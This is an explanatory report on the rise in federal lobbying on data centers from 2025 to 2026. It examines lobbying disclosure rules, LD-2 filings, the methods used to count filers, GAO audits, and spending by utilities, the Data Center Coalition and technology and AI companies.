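# The doubling of groups lobbying Washington on data centers, 2025 to 2026

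## Data centers, electricity bills and the federal lobbying record

More than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups disclosed lobbying the US federal government on data centers in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same quarter of 2025, according to a POLITICO review of lobbying filings (Cama, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, 2026).

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI models. The United States has about 4,000 of them, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). For two decades, most states and towns welcomed them with tax breaks and quick permits, but the scale of investment has since grown. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together plan more than $750 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 67 percent from 2025, and roughly three quarters of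 it is for AI.

The industry measures a data center by its power demand, in megawatts. At the end of 2024, the typical site in Virginia, where the business is most concentrated, had a demand of about 34 megawatts, while the large projects now in development average 62. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so a 62-megawatt site at full load needs about as much power as 50,000 homes. Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana will need 5,000 megawatts, about 80 times as much as that average project, and Meta is paying for ten new gas plants to supply it. Data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and Axios cites a forecast of almost 12 percent by 2030.

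### How one customer's costs reach other people's bills

An electric utility usually has a monopoly on the wires in its territory, and in exchange a state commission controls what it may charge. The utility builds a line or a power plant with investors' money, then asks the commission to let it recover the cost, plus a return, through rates over decades. The commission decides how much the utility may collect each year and divides that sum among classes of customers, known as ratepayers, such as households, shops and factories.

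This works well enough for most of the grid, because everybody uses it. It works less well for equipment that the utility built only because of one very big customer. The industry calls a customer a large load if its demand is big enough to require new grid equipment or power plants. Bills in Congress and the states set the threshold somewhere between 20 and 100 megawatts.

In a hypothetical case, a data center asks for a connection, and the utility builds a $40 million substation that serves no other customer. The utility recovers the money over 20 years, at $2 million a year, and earns 7.5 percent on the outstanding balance, which adds $3 million in the first year. Somebody therefore has to pay $5 million for the substation that year.

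- If the commission assigns the substation to the data center, the data center pays the full $5 million and no other bill moves.
- If the commission puts the substation into general rates, and the data center buys a fifth of the utility's power, the data center pays $1 million. The utility's other 200,000 customers pay the remaining $4 million, or $20 each.

That $4 million is cost shifting, which means that other ratepayers cover costs that one customer caused. Costs can also shift later. If the data center covered its full share for five years and then closed, the utility would still have $30 million to recover. Unless the contract required the departed customer to pay it, the remaining customers probably would. Regulators call these unrecovered costs stranded costs.

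Data centers can also save households money. A large customer that covers the cost of its own substation also pays toward existing lines and plants, which leaves less of that cost for everyone else. Utilities emphasize this point. Elizabeth Whitney, a lobbyist for electric cooperatives and municipal utilities, told Cama that utilities want rules that protect ratepayers but let them serve data centers in a way that "actually does benefit the grid overall."

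Data centers also raise electricity bills through the wholesale market, and dividing the cost of substations fairly won't prevent that. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, runs auctions in which power plants earn money for promising to be available when demand peaks. When demand grows faster than supply, the price of that promise, called the capacity price, rises for every buyer. PJM's capacity price rose elevenfold in a few years, Axios reports, and utilities pass the cost on to customers in their monthly bills. This is why some proposed laws would require data centers to bring their own power plants.

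### Who decides what

Federal and state governments share authority over these issues. Congress can write national law, but it has left retail electricity rates to the states since the 1930s. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, and it is weighing rules on how large loads connect to the grid. State utility commissions set retail rates, so they would make the choice in the substation example. The Ratepayer Protection Act, the data center bill that has come closest to passing Congress, reflects this split. It would direct state regulators to consider a standard that puts the cost of new generation on data centers, but it would not set rates itself.

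State legislatures set taxes and can also bind their utility commissions. *Data Centers and Their Energy Use*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that a search of a state legislation database found more than 190 data center bills in the first eleven months of 2025, about nine times the number for 2024. More than two dozen became law. At least nine of those laws offered tax breaks or other incentives to build, and at least six dealt with what other ratepayers pay. Minnesota's law requires new large customers, as a group, to cover all their grid costs, so one data center might help pay for another's substation, but households should not. Texas gave its commission much more discretion, telling it to support business development while keeping stranded costs down.

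Local zoning boards and county commissions usually decide whether a data center can be built, but states can overrule them to allow or block construction. Indiana and West Virginia passed laws in 2025 to speed up siting, and New York has since become the first state to enact a moratorium on large new data centers.

A company with one project in one county may need to persuade five sets of officials. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers only its contacts with the federal ones.

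### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes paid lobbyists register with Congress and report every quarter. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who keep the filings, set out the working rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). An organization has to register only if it meets both of two tests, one about people and one about money.

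Someone counts as a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time the person spends on that client over any three months. A lobbying contact is a call, letter, email or conversation with a covered official on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, White House staff and senior political appointees. Time spent researching and planning a contact counts toward the 20 percent.

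The rule lets some paid lobbying go unregistered. The guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent of his but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

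A lobbying firm must register for a client if it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. An organization with lobbyists on its own staff must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds took effect on 1 January 2025, and the Senate Office of Public Records still lists them as current. Congress's officers adjust them for inflation only every four years. The same thresholds therefore applied in the spring quarters of 2025 and 2026, so a threshold change cannot explain why the number of groups doubled.

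Registration is due within 45 days of a lobbyist being hired to make contacts or making a second contact, whichever comes first. The registrant, meaning whoever files, must then report every quarter until it formally ends the registration. If it did no lobbying in a quarter, it still files a report and ticks a box for "no activity."

The registrant and the client can be different bodies. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, while an organization with its own lobbyists files one report and counts as its own client. A company with in-house lobbyists and three outside firms therefore appears in four reports but is one client. A trade association is a separate client from its members. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main association, is one client, and its members Amazon, Google and Microsoft are three more if they also lobby under their own names.

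### What a quarterly report contains

Each registrant files a form called the LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The deadline for April to June 2026 was Monday, 20 July. Since the end of July, anyone has been able to search the House and Senate records together on a single federal site (State and Federal Communications, *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches*, 2026).

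The form has 29 numbered lines:

| Lines | What the filer enters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | The registrant's name, address and contact person; the client's name; House and Senate ID numbers |
| 8 to 11 | Year and quarter; whether the report corrects an earlier one, ends the registration or covers a quarter without lobbying |
| 12 | For a lobbying firm: total lobbying income from this client |
| 13 and 14 | For an organization with its own lobbyists: total lobbying expenses, and the accounting method |
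| 15 | A general issue code, with a separate page for each code |
| 16 | The specific issues, in the filer's own words |
| 17 | The houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted |
| 18 | The lobbyists active in this issue area, with covered government posts they held in the previous 20 years |
| 19 | Any foreign entity's interest in the issues |
| 20 to 28 | Changes to the registration, such as a new address, departed lobbyists, dropped issues or new affiliates |
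| 29 | Lobbyists' convictions for bribery, fraud and similar crimes |

The disclosure form has no line for whether the client supports or opposes a bill. Line 17 also doesn't show which senator or representative a lobbyist met. U.S. Congress' *Lobbying Disclosure Electronic Filing Lobby Registration and Reporting System User Manual* (2019) instructs filers to name the chamber or agency but not the individual office.

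Lines 15 and 16 matter most for anyone who wants to count data center lobbying. The U.S. House of Representatives publishes a list of 79 codes for line 15, including codes for tobacco, firearms, beverages and postal matters, but none for data centers or AI. Filers have to choose a related code, such as ENG for energy, UTI for utilities, CPI for the computer industry or RES for real estate and land use, and most lobbying reported under those codes has nothing to do with data centers.

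That leaves the free text on line 16. For example, a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that the lobbyist Tom Lawler signed in August lists the phrase "Powering AI" and six bills under ENG, including the Ratepayer Protection Act, the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act and the High-Capacity Grid Act. Under SCI, for science and technology, it lists a bill on liquid cooling for AI. Only one of the seven bills, the Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act, has "data center" in its title, and a search for that phrase would miss the report if that bill were not listed.

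Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a bill number alone is inadequate because a member of the public should be able to learn the client's specific issue from the lobbying report itself. Congress instructs filers to give the bill's number, its title and the sections that interest the client. Many stop at the title, and some write only a sentence about giving the client strategic advice.

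Outside checks on the reports are limited. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of Congress, sampled 101 LD-2 reports and asked the filers for supporting paperwork. It estimated that filers could document the money in 94 percent of reports and every issue code in 87 percent. But the main elements GAO tested include the issue codes and not the free text beneath them, and the law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who failed to register.

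The dollar figures are even less precise. A filer with less than $5,000 of lobbying income or expenses ticks a box instead of giving an amount. Everyone else gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. An organization with its own lobbyists must include what it paid to outside firms, and those firms report the same money as income. Adding up all the reports therefore counts some money twice.

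The choice of accounting method on line 14 also makes totals hard to compare. Method A uses the Act's definitions, and its total generally excludes lobbying of state officials and appeals to the public. Methods B and C use definitions from tax law, and organizations using them may not subtract spending on those activities. Two utilities that spend the same amount on federal lobbying could therefore correctly report different totals.

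Whichever method a group uses, it reports one total for the quarter and does not divide it by issue. The conservation group Defenders of Wildlife (2026) reported $270,000 for April to June 2026. Its report covers six issue codes and names dozens of bills, mostly on forests, wildlife and offshore drilling. The energy page lists only the Protect American AI Act of 2026. Some of the $270,000, perhaps very little, went to that bill, but readers cannot work out how much from the filing.

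## The count of groups in the second quarter of 2026

Cama published the count on 28 July 2026, eight days after the reports for April to June were due. Cama compared those reports with the ones for the same months of 2025, which makes sense because lobbying follows the congressional calendar. But the article gives the totals only as "more than 200" entities in 2026 and "fewer than 100" a year earlier.

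The number of groups "more than doubled," as the article's first sentence states. The summary above the article has the number as "has doubled," which doesn't fit the totals. Even the closest totals the bounds allow, 99 and 201, differ by a factor of 2.03. If the totals were 70 and 210, the number would have tripled.

Electric utilities were among the most active groups. The filers also included technology companies such as Oracle and Intel, real estate developers, labor unions whose members build data centers, and environmental groups. Each group counts once, so Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that supports a moratorium and reported spending less than $5,000 on lobbying in the quarter, counts the same as Google.

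The article also reports that about three dozen companies said they lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, so fewer than one in five of the groups named the bill that has come closest to passing. More than 20 companies or groups named action by the executive branch, such as FERC's proposals. For another bill, the GRID Act, Cama reports more than a dozen filings rather than a number of groups, and one client can appear in several filings.

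POLITICO attributes the totals to a review of new disclosures but does not give its search terms, a list of the groups or the dates it downloaded the records. It also describes the two totals differently, saying that the 2026 groups lobbied on electricity rates, a national moratorium and FERC's rules for connecting large users, while the 2025 groups lobbied on "data center matters." POLITICO probably ran the same search on both years and gave the three topics as examples. If it instead counted only groups that lobbied on those topics in 2026, the real increase was larger than the one it reported.

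*Data Center Energy Concerns Drive Federal Lobbying To Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) retold the POLITICO story the same day without any new data, but added a claim, found only in its headline, that lobbying had reached a record. POLITICO's count doesn't support that claim because it covers only two quarters, and a record would have to be checked against every earlier quarter, including the first of 2026. The headline may well be right, given how new the issue is in Congress.

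### How a filing becomes part of the count

The filings are public, so anyone can try to repeat the count. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a site that republishes the House and Senate records, shows 97,543 reports for 2025, or about 24,000 a quarter. Data centers have no issue code of their own, so the obvious method is to search the free text on line 16 and then merge the reports for the same client.

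The count depends a lot on the search term. The *Lobbying Report* that Tom Lawler signed on 17 August 2026 contains "data center" only in the title of one bill, so a search for "data center" would find the report but a search for the plural would not. A reader who ignored the bill titles would have to decide whether "Powering AI" means data centers. It very likely does, since the same page lists the Ratepayer Protection Act.

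Two reports from 2025 are different. One, listed on congress.wiki as *2025 third_quarter Filing*, is mostly about energy tax credits and electric trucks. It ends with "issues related to AI/datacenters and energy supply," which a search for "data center" would miss because "datacenters" has no space.

The other is Google's report for the fourth quarter of 2025, which covers $3.4 million of lobbying and mentions data centers once, as "foreign data centers." Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, reporters for the news organization NOTUS, reviewed it along with dozens of other reports in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump to support ...*.

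| Rule for counting a report | *Lobbying Report*, August 2026 | congress.wiki filing, third quarter of 2025 | Google, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "data center" | Counted | Missed | Counted |
| Contains "data centers" | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Contains "data center" or "datacenter" | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Contains "H.R. 9340," the Ratepayer Protection Act | Counted | Missed | Missed |
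| A reader judges that the client lobbied on data centers in the United States | Probably counted | Counted | Unclear |

The bill number gives the cleanest result for a single quarter, but it can't be used to compare 2026 with 2025 because the bill did not exist in 2025. The third rule is probably the best automated method for comparisons over time.

Merging the reports also introduces errors. When one lobbying firm hires another to help with a client, U.S. House of Representatives guidance tells the second firm to name its client as "F on behalf of P," where F is the first firm and P is the original client. Anyone who sorts the reports by client name will then find P under two names and may count it twice. Five of the 101 reports in GAO's latest audit sample name a client that way, including one for "Dentons US LLP on behalf of DeKalb County, Georgia." Parent companies and subsidiaries can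 also register separately if each employs its own lobbyists.

### What the count leaves out

Vague wording is the most obvious reason a count would miss groups. A report for $50,000 of lobbying, reproduced in congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* (2026), mentions "data center facilities" on its manufacturing page but uses "advanced computing infrastructure" and "energy-intensive digital technologies" on its science page. Had the client lobbied only on the science issues, a search for data centers would have missed it. The search would also miss a utility that writes "energy infrastructure" or "large load interconnection" instead.

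The line 16 instructions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two* tell filers, in capital letters, to "BE SPECIFIC" and ask for detailed descriptions of any issue that is not a bill. But enforcement concentrates on people who fail to file at all, so a filer who submits a vague report on time faces little risk of a penalty. GAO reports that Congress's officers sent federal prosecutors 12,391 referrals over missing quarterly or contribution reports for the years 2016 to 2025. Filers had since supplied the missing reports in about 46 percent of those cases, and the prosecutors reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

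Some reports arrive too late to be counted. Lawler signed his report 20 days after POLITICO published, so the count cannot include that version, although it may include an earlier one if the August report was a correction. Registrations for new clients can also arrive late, since a lobbying firm hired on 20 June had 45 days to register, until 4 August.

Late filing may also affect the two years unequally. By July 2026, late reports and corrections for spring 2025 had been accumulating for a year, and those for spring 2026 for about a week. If POLITICO searched both sets of records that month, the 2026 total is less complete, and the true increase is somewhat larger than reported. If it used a spring 2025 count made at the time, late filing has little effect on the comparison.

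Small organizations new to lobbying can fall below the registration thresholds and go uncounted, but those already registered must keep reporting. That is presumably why Food & Water Watch appears in the record with less than $5,000 of spending, when the threshold is $16,000. A residents' association that spent $5,000 on its first trip to Washington would not have to file anything. The count therefore overrepresents organizations that were already lobbying on some issue.

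The count also leaves out companies that lobby only through a trade association, because only the association is the client. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, the filer normally has to disclose a member that pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and helps direct it, but lists that member as an affiliate, separately from the client.

### What exaggerates the increase

Relabeling, by contrast, raises the count. Exelon, a utility company, reported lobbying in late 2025 on "resource adequacy, reliability, and data center load growth matters," according to Larreal and colleagues. A utility might lobby in any year on reliability or on resource adequacy, which means having enough power plants to meet peak demand. Adding data centers to the list would bring such a company into the count, even if it sent the same lobbyists to the same meetings as before.

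This may have happened often. Elizabeth Whitney, the lobbyist for electric cooperatives and municipal utilities, told Cama, "At this point, almost all my clients are lobbying on this." Her clients needed lobbyists for power policy long before data centers became a political issue. Some have surely taken on new work, because Congress and FERC were considering new rules. Others may have relabeled an old concern about who pays for the grid as a data center issue. The filings don't show which clients did which, and many are probably doing some of both.

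New bills have a similar effect. Congress numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and every data center bill that Cama names dates from after June 2025. One is the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act. House instructions require a bill's title as well as its number, so a group that lists this bill by its full name automatically puts "data centers" in its report. In spring 2025, a group with the same worry about rates had no such title to copy.

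The GRID Act alone can explain only a small part of the increase, since it appeared in just over a dozen filings and the count rose by more than 100 groups. Other bill titles also contain the phrase, as Lawler's report illustrates, and nobody has published a count of the groups included only because of a title. Those groups may still be lobbying on data centers. A bill that would make data centers build their own power plants gives utilities and developers a reason to lobby Congress, so new bills increase both the lobbying and the number of search hits.

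A count of groups also misses changes in what each company lobbies on. In late 2025, Google's report made a single reference to data centers, about foreign facilities, and a search for "data center" would have counted the company once. Amazon would also have counted once, although its report for the same quarter named "data centers," "grid modernization" and "energy production" among its issues. In the second quarter of 2026, Google disclosed lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill directly relevant to its American business. Google still counts once, even though its disclosed lobbying on American data centers had become much more concrete.

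Even the late 2025 report is hard to classify. Larreal and colleagues note that Google also lobbied on the electricity grid that quarter, which may have concerned its data centers without being described that way. Google did not comment on the record.

With a list of the groups, anyone could look up each client's report for spring 2025 and see whether the client was absent from the register, lobbied on unrelated matters or already worked on electricity. If many were absent or lobbied on unrelated matters, that would mean data centers had drawn new participants into the debate. Relabeling would remain a serious explanation if many had already worked on electricity.

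### How accurate the filings are

The count is also accurate only if groups lobbied on what they reported. The best check is GAO's annual audit, the latest of which is dated 30 June 2026. GAO sampled 101 reports from 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. That period includes the quarter POLITICO used as its baseline, but not the second quarter of 2026. The audit excluded reports with no lobbying activity or with less than $5,000 of income or expenses, so a report like Food & Water Watch's would have been left out.

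From the filers' paperwork, the auditors estimated the following shares for all reports of this kind:

| What the filer reported | Reports with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issue codes | 87% |
| Lobbying the Senate | 84% of reports that named it |
| Lobbying the House | 82% of reports that named it |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% of reports that named any |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

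The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for the agencies. The true figure for issue codes could therefore be as low as 77 percent. Three percent of reports had evidence for only some of their codes, and 10 percent had evidence for none.

The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep paperwork, so missing paperwork does not prove that a report is wrong. But filers did correct nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them. An estimated 22 percent of all reports may also have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job, though that error doesn't affect a count of data center groups.

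A mistake in GAO's audits is more relevant. GAO found that from 2016 to 2024 it had tested every issue code, agency and lobbyist on a form, including some that filers had not confirmed as relevant to that quarter. It recalculated the results using only the relevant entries. Some forms evidently contain entries that do not belong, perhaps because filers copy the previous quarter's report and forget to delete the old ones. For issue codes, the correction raised the share of fully documented reports by at most two percentage points in any year, so the problem looks small. Leftover phrases in the free text could be more common, but the auditors did not test that text.

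Errors of this kind would affect the size of the count much more than its growth. If 13 percent of the groups in each year had not lobbied on data centers, a count of 100 would fall to 87 and a count of 200 to 174, and the number would still have doubled. Errors could produce the doubling only if the error rate had jumped between 2025 and 2026. GAO found no significant change from the previous year in the documentation of issue codes, but its samples are too small to detect modest changes and none yet covers spring 2026.

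### The wider trend and the third quarter

Lobbying in general has also grown. LegiList counts 18,027 clients in 2024 and 20,123 in 2025, a rise of 12 percent, and 20,428 so far in 2026. These annual figures are a rough guide at best to a single quarter, but they suggest that the general increase explains only a small part of the growth in data center groups. A 12 percent rise would have taken their number from fewer than 100 to no more than about 111. Two hundred groups are about 1 percent of all federal lobbying clients in a year.

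Reports for the third quarter of 2026 were due on 20 October, but no news outlet or watchdog appears to have published a comparable count of data center groups. Coverage focused on spending instead. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Both figures cover everything these companies lobby on. The longer series in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* isn't comparable either, because it counts individual lobbyists and combines data centers with AI and autonomous vehicles.

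The two data points are a year apart, so they don't show whether the number of groups rose steadily or jumped in a single quarter, or whether it kept rising after June. The House committee voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act in July, so any lobbying in the final days before the vote falls in the third quarter.

### What the doubling establishes

The count rose by at least 102 groups. Relabeling and bill titles could explain the whole increase only if they accounted for more than half of the groups in the 2026 total and none in the 2025 total. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out without POLITICO's list.

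The number of organizations that told Congress data centers were among the subjects they lobbied on doubled between spring 2025 and spring 2026. This is good evidence that the issue had spread to more of the organizations that lobby in Washington, but weak evidence of how much lobbying they did, since a passing mention and a full campaign each add one group to the count. The doubling alone doesn't show which side was gaining, because supporters and opponents of the same bill are counted alike.

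## Lobbyists and spending over a longer period

For *Generative Influence* (2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen searched House lobbying reports from 2020 through 2025, a longer period than POLITICO covered. The search terms were artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centers, plus variants and a few related terms such as "large language model." About 90 percent of the lobbyists it found for 2025 had used an AI term, so most of the study is about AI. In a separate count for data centers, the number of lobbyists mentioning them rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025.

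The study puts this rise at "nearly 500 percent" in its key findings and 449 percent in the main text. Only "nearly 500 percent" matches its counts of 68 lobbyists at the start and more than 400 at the end. A 449 percent rise from 68 would give 373 lobbyists, while a rise of 490 to 499 percent would give 401 to 407. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the count. By either figure, the number of data center lobbyists grew more than fivefold in three years.

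Over the same three years, the total number of federal lobbyists rose only 8 percent, from 12,663 to 13,699, according to figures that Public Citizen took from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. About one federal lobbyist in 186 mentioned data centers in 2022, and about one in 34 did in 2025. The number who mentioned any of the study's AI issues grew 168 percent. The number who mentioned data centers grew much faster, though from a very small base.

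These yearly totals include anyone who mentioned data centers in at least one quarter, so they can't be compared directly with POLITICO's quarterly count of groups. Both depend on the search terms used.

### People, clients and pairs

Public Citizen measures AI lobbying by counting the people who lobbied, the clients they lobbied for, and the lobbyist-client pairs. A lobbyist with five clients counts as one person but five pairs.

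Suppose a utility has two lobbyists, Ruiz and Chen, and a technology company has one, Patel. The next year, either a developer and a labor union both hire Ruiz and Chen as well, or the utility hires four more lobbyists and nothing else changes.

| | People | Clients | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second year, if two new clients hire Ruiz and Chen | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Second year, if the utility hires four more lobbyists | 7 | 2 | 7 |

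The number of lobbyist-client pairs rises when lobbyists take on new clients or when the utility hires more lobbyists, so the total of seven doesn't show which happened. Counting only lobbyists would miss the new clients, and counting only clients would miss the utility's hiring.

The number of people lobbying on AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025. The number of lobbyist-client pairs rose 265 percent, from 1,672 to 6,110, so the average AI lobbyist went from 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. The number of clients more than tripled, from just over 300 to more than 1,000. For data centers, the study gives only the number of lobbyists. If each of them also took on more clients on average, the number of pairs grew even faster than the number of lobbyists.

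POLITICO's method would count each company once, however many lobbyists it had, so it would miss growth within a company's lobbying team. OpenSecrets reporter Carolyn Neugarten found that Meta had 21 more lobbyists in 2025 than the year before, and that OpenAI went from three in 2023 to 18 in 2024. The article calls OpenAI's increase nearly sevenfold, but it is sixfold.

None of the three units measures effort, and neither does POLITICO's count of groups.

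### Adding up the money

Total spending is a flawed measure of lobbying effort because adding up all the reports counts the fees of outside firms twice. If a company spends $500,000 on lobbying in a quarter, including $150,000 for an outside firm, its report and the firm's add up to $650,000.

Leaving out the firms' reports would instead undercount spending, because many clients have no lobbyists of their own and appear only in those reports. For each organization and year, LegiList therefore counts the larger of the organization's own figure and the total fees its firms reported. In 2025, firms reported $2.81 billion in fees, and organizations with their own lobbyists reported $3.34 billion in expenses. LegiList's total is $5.33 billion. Adding the two figures would give $6.16 billion and overstate spending by about $826 million, more than the increase in federal lobbying spending from 2024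 to 2025.

LegiList's rule works only if organizations follow the instructions. If a company wrongly leaves its outside firms' fees out of its own report, the rule will usually miss that money.

### The Data Center Coalition

The Data Center Coalition's spending is the closest thing to a direct measure of data center lobbying, because the association exists to represent the industry and almost all of its lobbying should concern data centers. OpenSecrets' *Behind the AI boom* (2025) gives the figures for the first three quarters of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the figure for the first quarter of 2026.

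| Quarter | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $123,000 | OpenSecrets |
| April to June 2025 | $125,000 | OpenSecrets |
| July to September 2025 | $360,000 | OpenSecrets |
| October to December 2025 | More than $500,000 | Larreal and colleagues |
| January to March 2026 | $420,000 | Axios |

The last two rows conflict. Axios calls the first quarter of 2026 the coalition's biggest ever, which can't be right if the coalition spent more than $500,000 in the previous quarter.

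The most likely explanation is double counting, since the coalition files its own reports and also hires outside firms. Larreal and colleagues write that the total for late 2025 included $50,000 "specifically on data-center-related lobbying," but an LD-2 report has no line for that split, and it would be odd for a data center association to spend only a tenth of its lobbying money on data centers. The $50,000 is more likely one outside firm's fee, from a report that listed no other subject. If the reporters added such fees to the coalition's own total, both accounts can be correct. That would require the coalition's own report to show no more than $420,000 and the fees to total more than $80,000.

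The coalition's spending more than tripled from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, a comparison that doesn't depend on the disputed quarter. Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil* gives the same figures for both quarters and credits them to OpenSecrets.

The coalition's spending was still low in the spring of 2025, the quarter POLITICO used as its baseline, and almost tripled in the next quarter. Other groups may also have started lobbying on data centers in the second half of 2025, but one association's budget is weak evidence for that. News coverage of the coalition's spending appears to stop at the first quarter of 2026, so the figures don't cover the quarter in which POLITICO found more than 200 groups.

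The coalition is small. Its revenue rose from $582,558 in 2022 to more than $2.5 million in 2023, and it had 15 full-time staff by September 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics*). At $420,000 a quarter, its federal lobbying would cost about $1.7 million a year, or two thirds of its 2023 revenue, so its revenue has probably grown since then. Amazon, a member, spent $4.4 million on its own lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as the coalition.

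Part of the increase may also be spending on state lobbying. The coalition lobbies in many states, and its federal reports include that spending if it uses accounting method B or C.

### Utilities

Utilities spent $132 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and were on track to spend $150 million in 2025, according to OpenSecrets figures in Bloomberg Law's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025). The 2025 total, projected in November before fourth-quarter reports were due, would be the highest since 2010. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, said the power sector was now on roughly the same footing as oil and gas, hospitals and securities.

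The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, spent a total of $2.33 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025, Larreal and colleagues report. Exelon spent $460,000 and American Electric Power $360,000. All three listed data centers among the issues they lobbied on. Dominion Energy, which supplies much of northern Virginia's data center industry, had spent $2.4 million on lobbying in 2025 by early November, according to Neugarten.

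Cama reports that the energy sector's biggest lobbying spenders in the second quarter of 2026 were Pacific Gas and Electric, with $3.5 million, and Southern Company, with $3.2 million. Each spent about eight times as much as the Data Center Coalition did in its highest confirmed quarter, but the utilities' totals also cover lobbying on issues other than data centers.

### Technology and AI companies

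In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying, Oracle $2 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled.

The older companies did not increase their spending. Seven of the largest technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Tesla, together spent $21.25 million, almost the same as in the first quarter. Meta's spending fell 15 percent. Google and Microsoft are both building data centers on an enormous scale, but Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, puts their lobbying spending for the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million and about $5 million, roughly what each had spent in previous years.

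The political reform group Issue One tracks a somewhat different set, 11 technology and AI companies plus their main trade associations. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts their spending at $20 million for the first quarter, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts it at $41.8 million for the first half of the year. They therefore spent about $21.8 million in the second quarter, 9 percent more than in the first. The later article's subheading mistakenly assigns the whole $41.8 million to April through June. At $230,000 a day, spending that much takes about six months.

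Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, slightly less than in the second. POGO puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million. But *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts it at nearly $6 million and reports record spending by each company.

The same gap appears a quarter earlier. POGO reports that the three companies' spending rose 23 percent from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's figures for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The consistent difference of just over $1.5 million suggests that the two counts use different methods. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to the companies' own totals, or its figures may be higher for another reason. Stan's figures also show an increase between the two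 quarters, of about a third.

### How much of the money concerns data centers

A company's lobbying total is only an upper limit on what it disclosed spending on data centers, and the subjects on its reports show how much lower the real amount could be. Axios reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Microsoft concentrated on AI in education, taxes, digital trade, children's online safety, software patents, cloud computing and copyright. Anthropic spent $1.6 million that quarter, up from $360,000 a year earlier, but it was also fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its AI. Its report listed energy infrastructure and permitting, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the extra $1.24 million went to those subjects and how much went to the Pentagon dispute.

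A *Lobbying Report* that Stacey Scholl signed in January 2026 is a rare exception because it covers only data centers. Its energy and science pages contain the same sentence about data center operations and development. All the income on a report like that comes from data center lobbying. Adding up only such reports would give a minimum for spending on data center lobbying, but it would leave out nearly all the large companies, because they lobby on many subjects.

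Sector totals are even harder to interpret. Neugarten links data centers to more than $226 million of lobbying in 2025 by the "electric manufacturing and equipment sector." That sector includes Microsoft and Oracle, although its name suggests makers of transformers and turbines. The $226 million also covers its members' lobbying on all issues.

Counting only the filings that mention a particular bill still doesn't show how much was spent lobbying on it. Techstrong's *Follow the Lobby Money* found 53 filings for the second quarter of 2026 that mentioned the Ratepayer Protection Act. They came from 50 organizations and named 206 lobbyists. Cama had counted about three dozen companies, but Techstrong published later, so late filings may account for part of the difference. The organizations Techstrong found reported spending about $42.4 million on lobbying across all issues. Their spending on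 the bill would be $4.2 million if it made up a tenth of that total, or $424,000 if it made up a hundredth.

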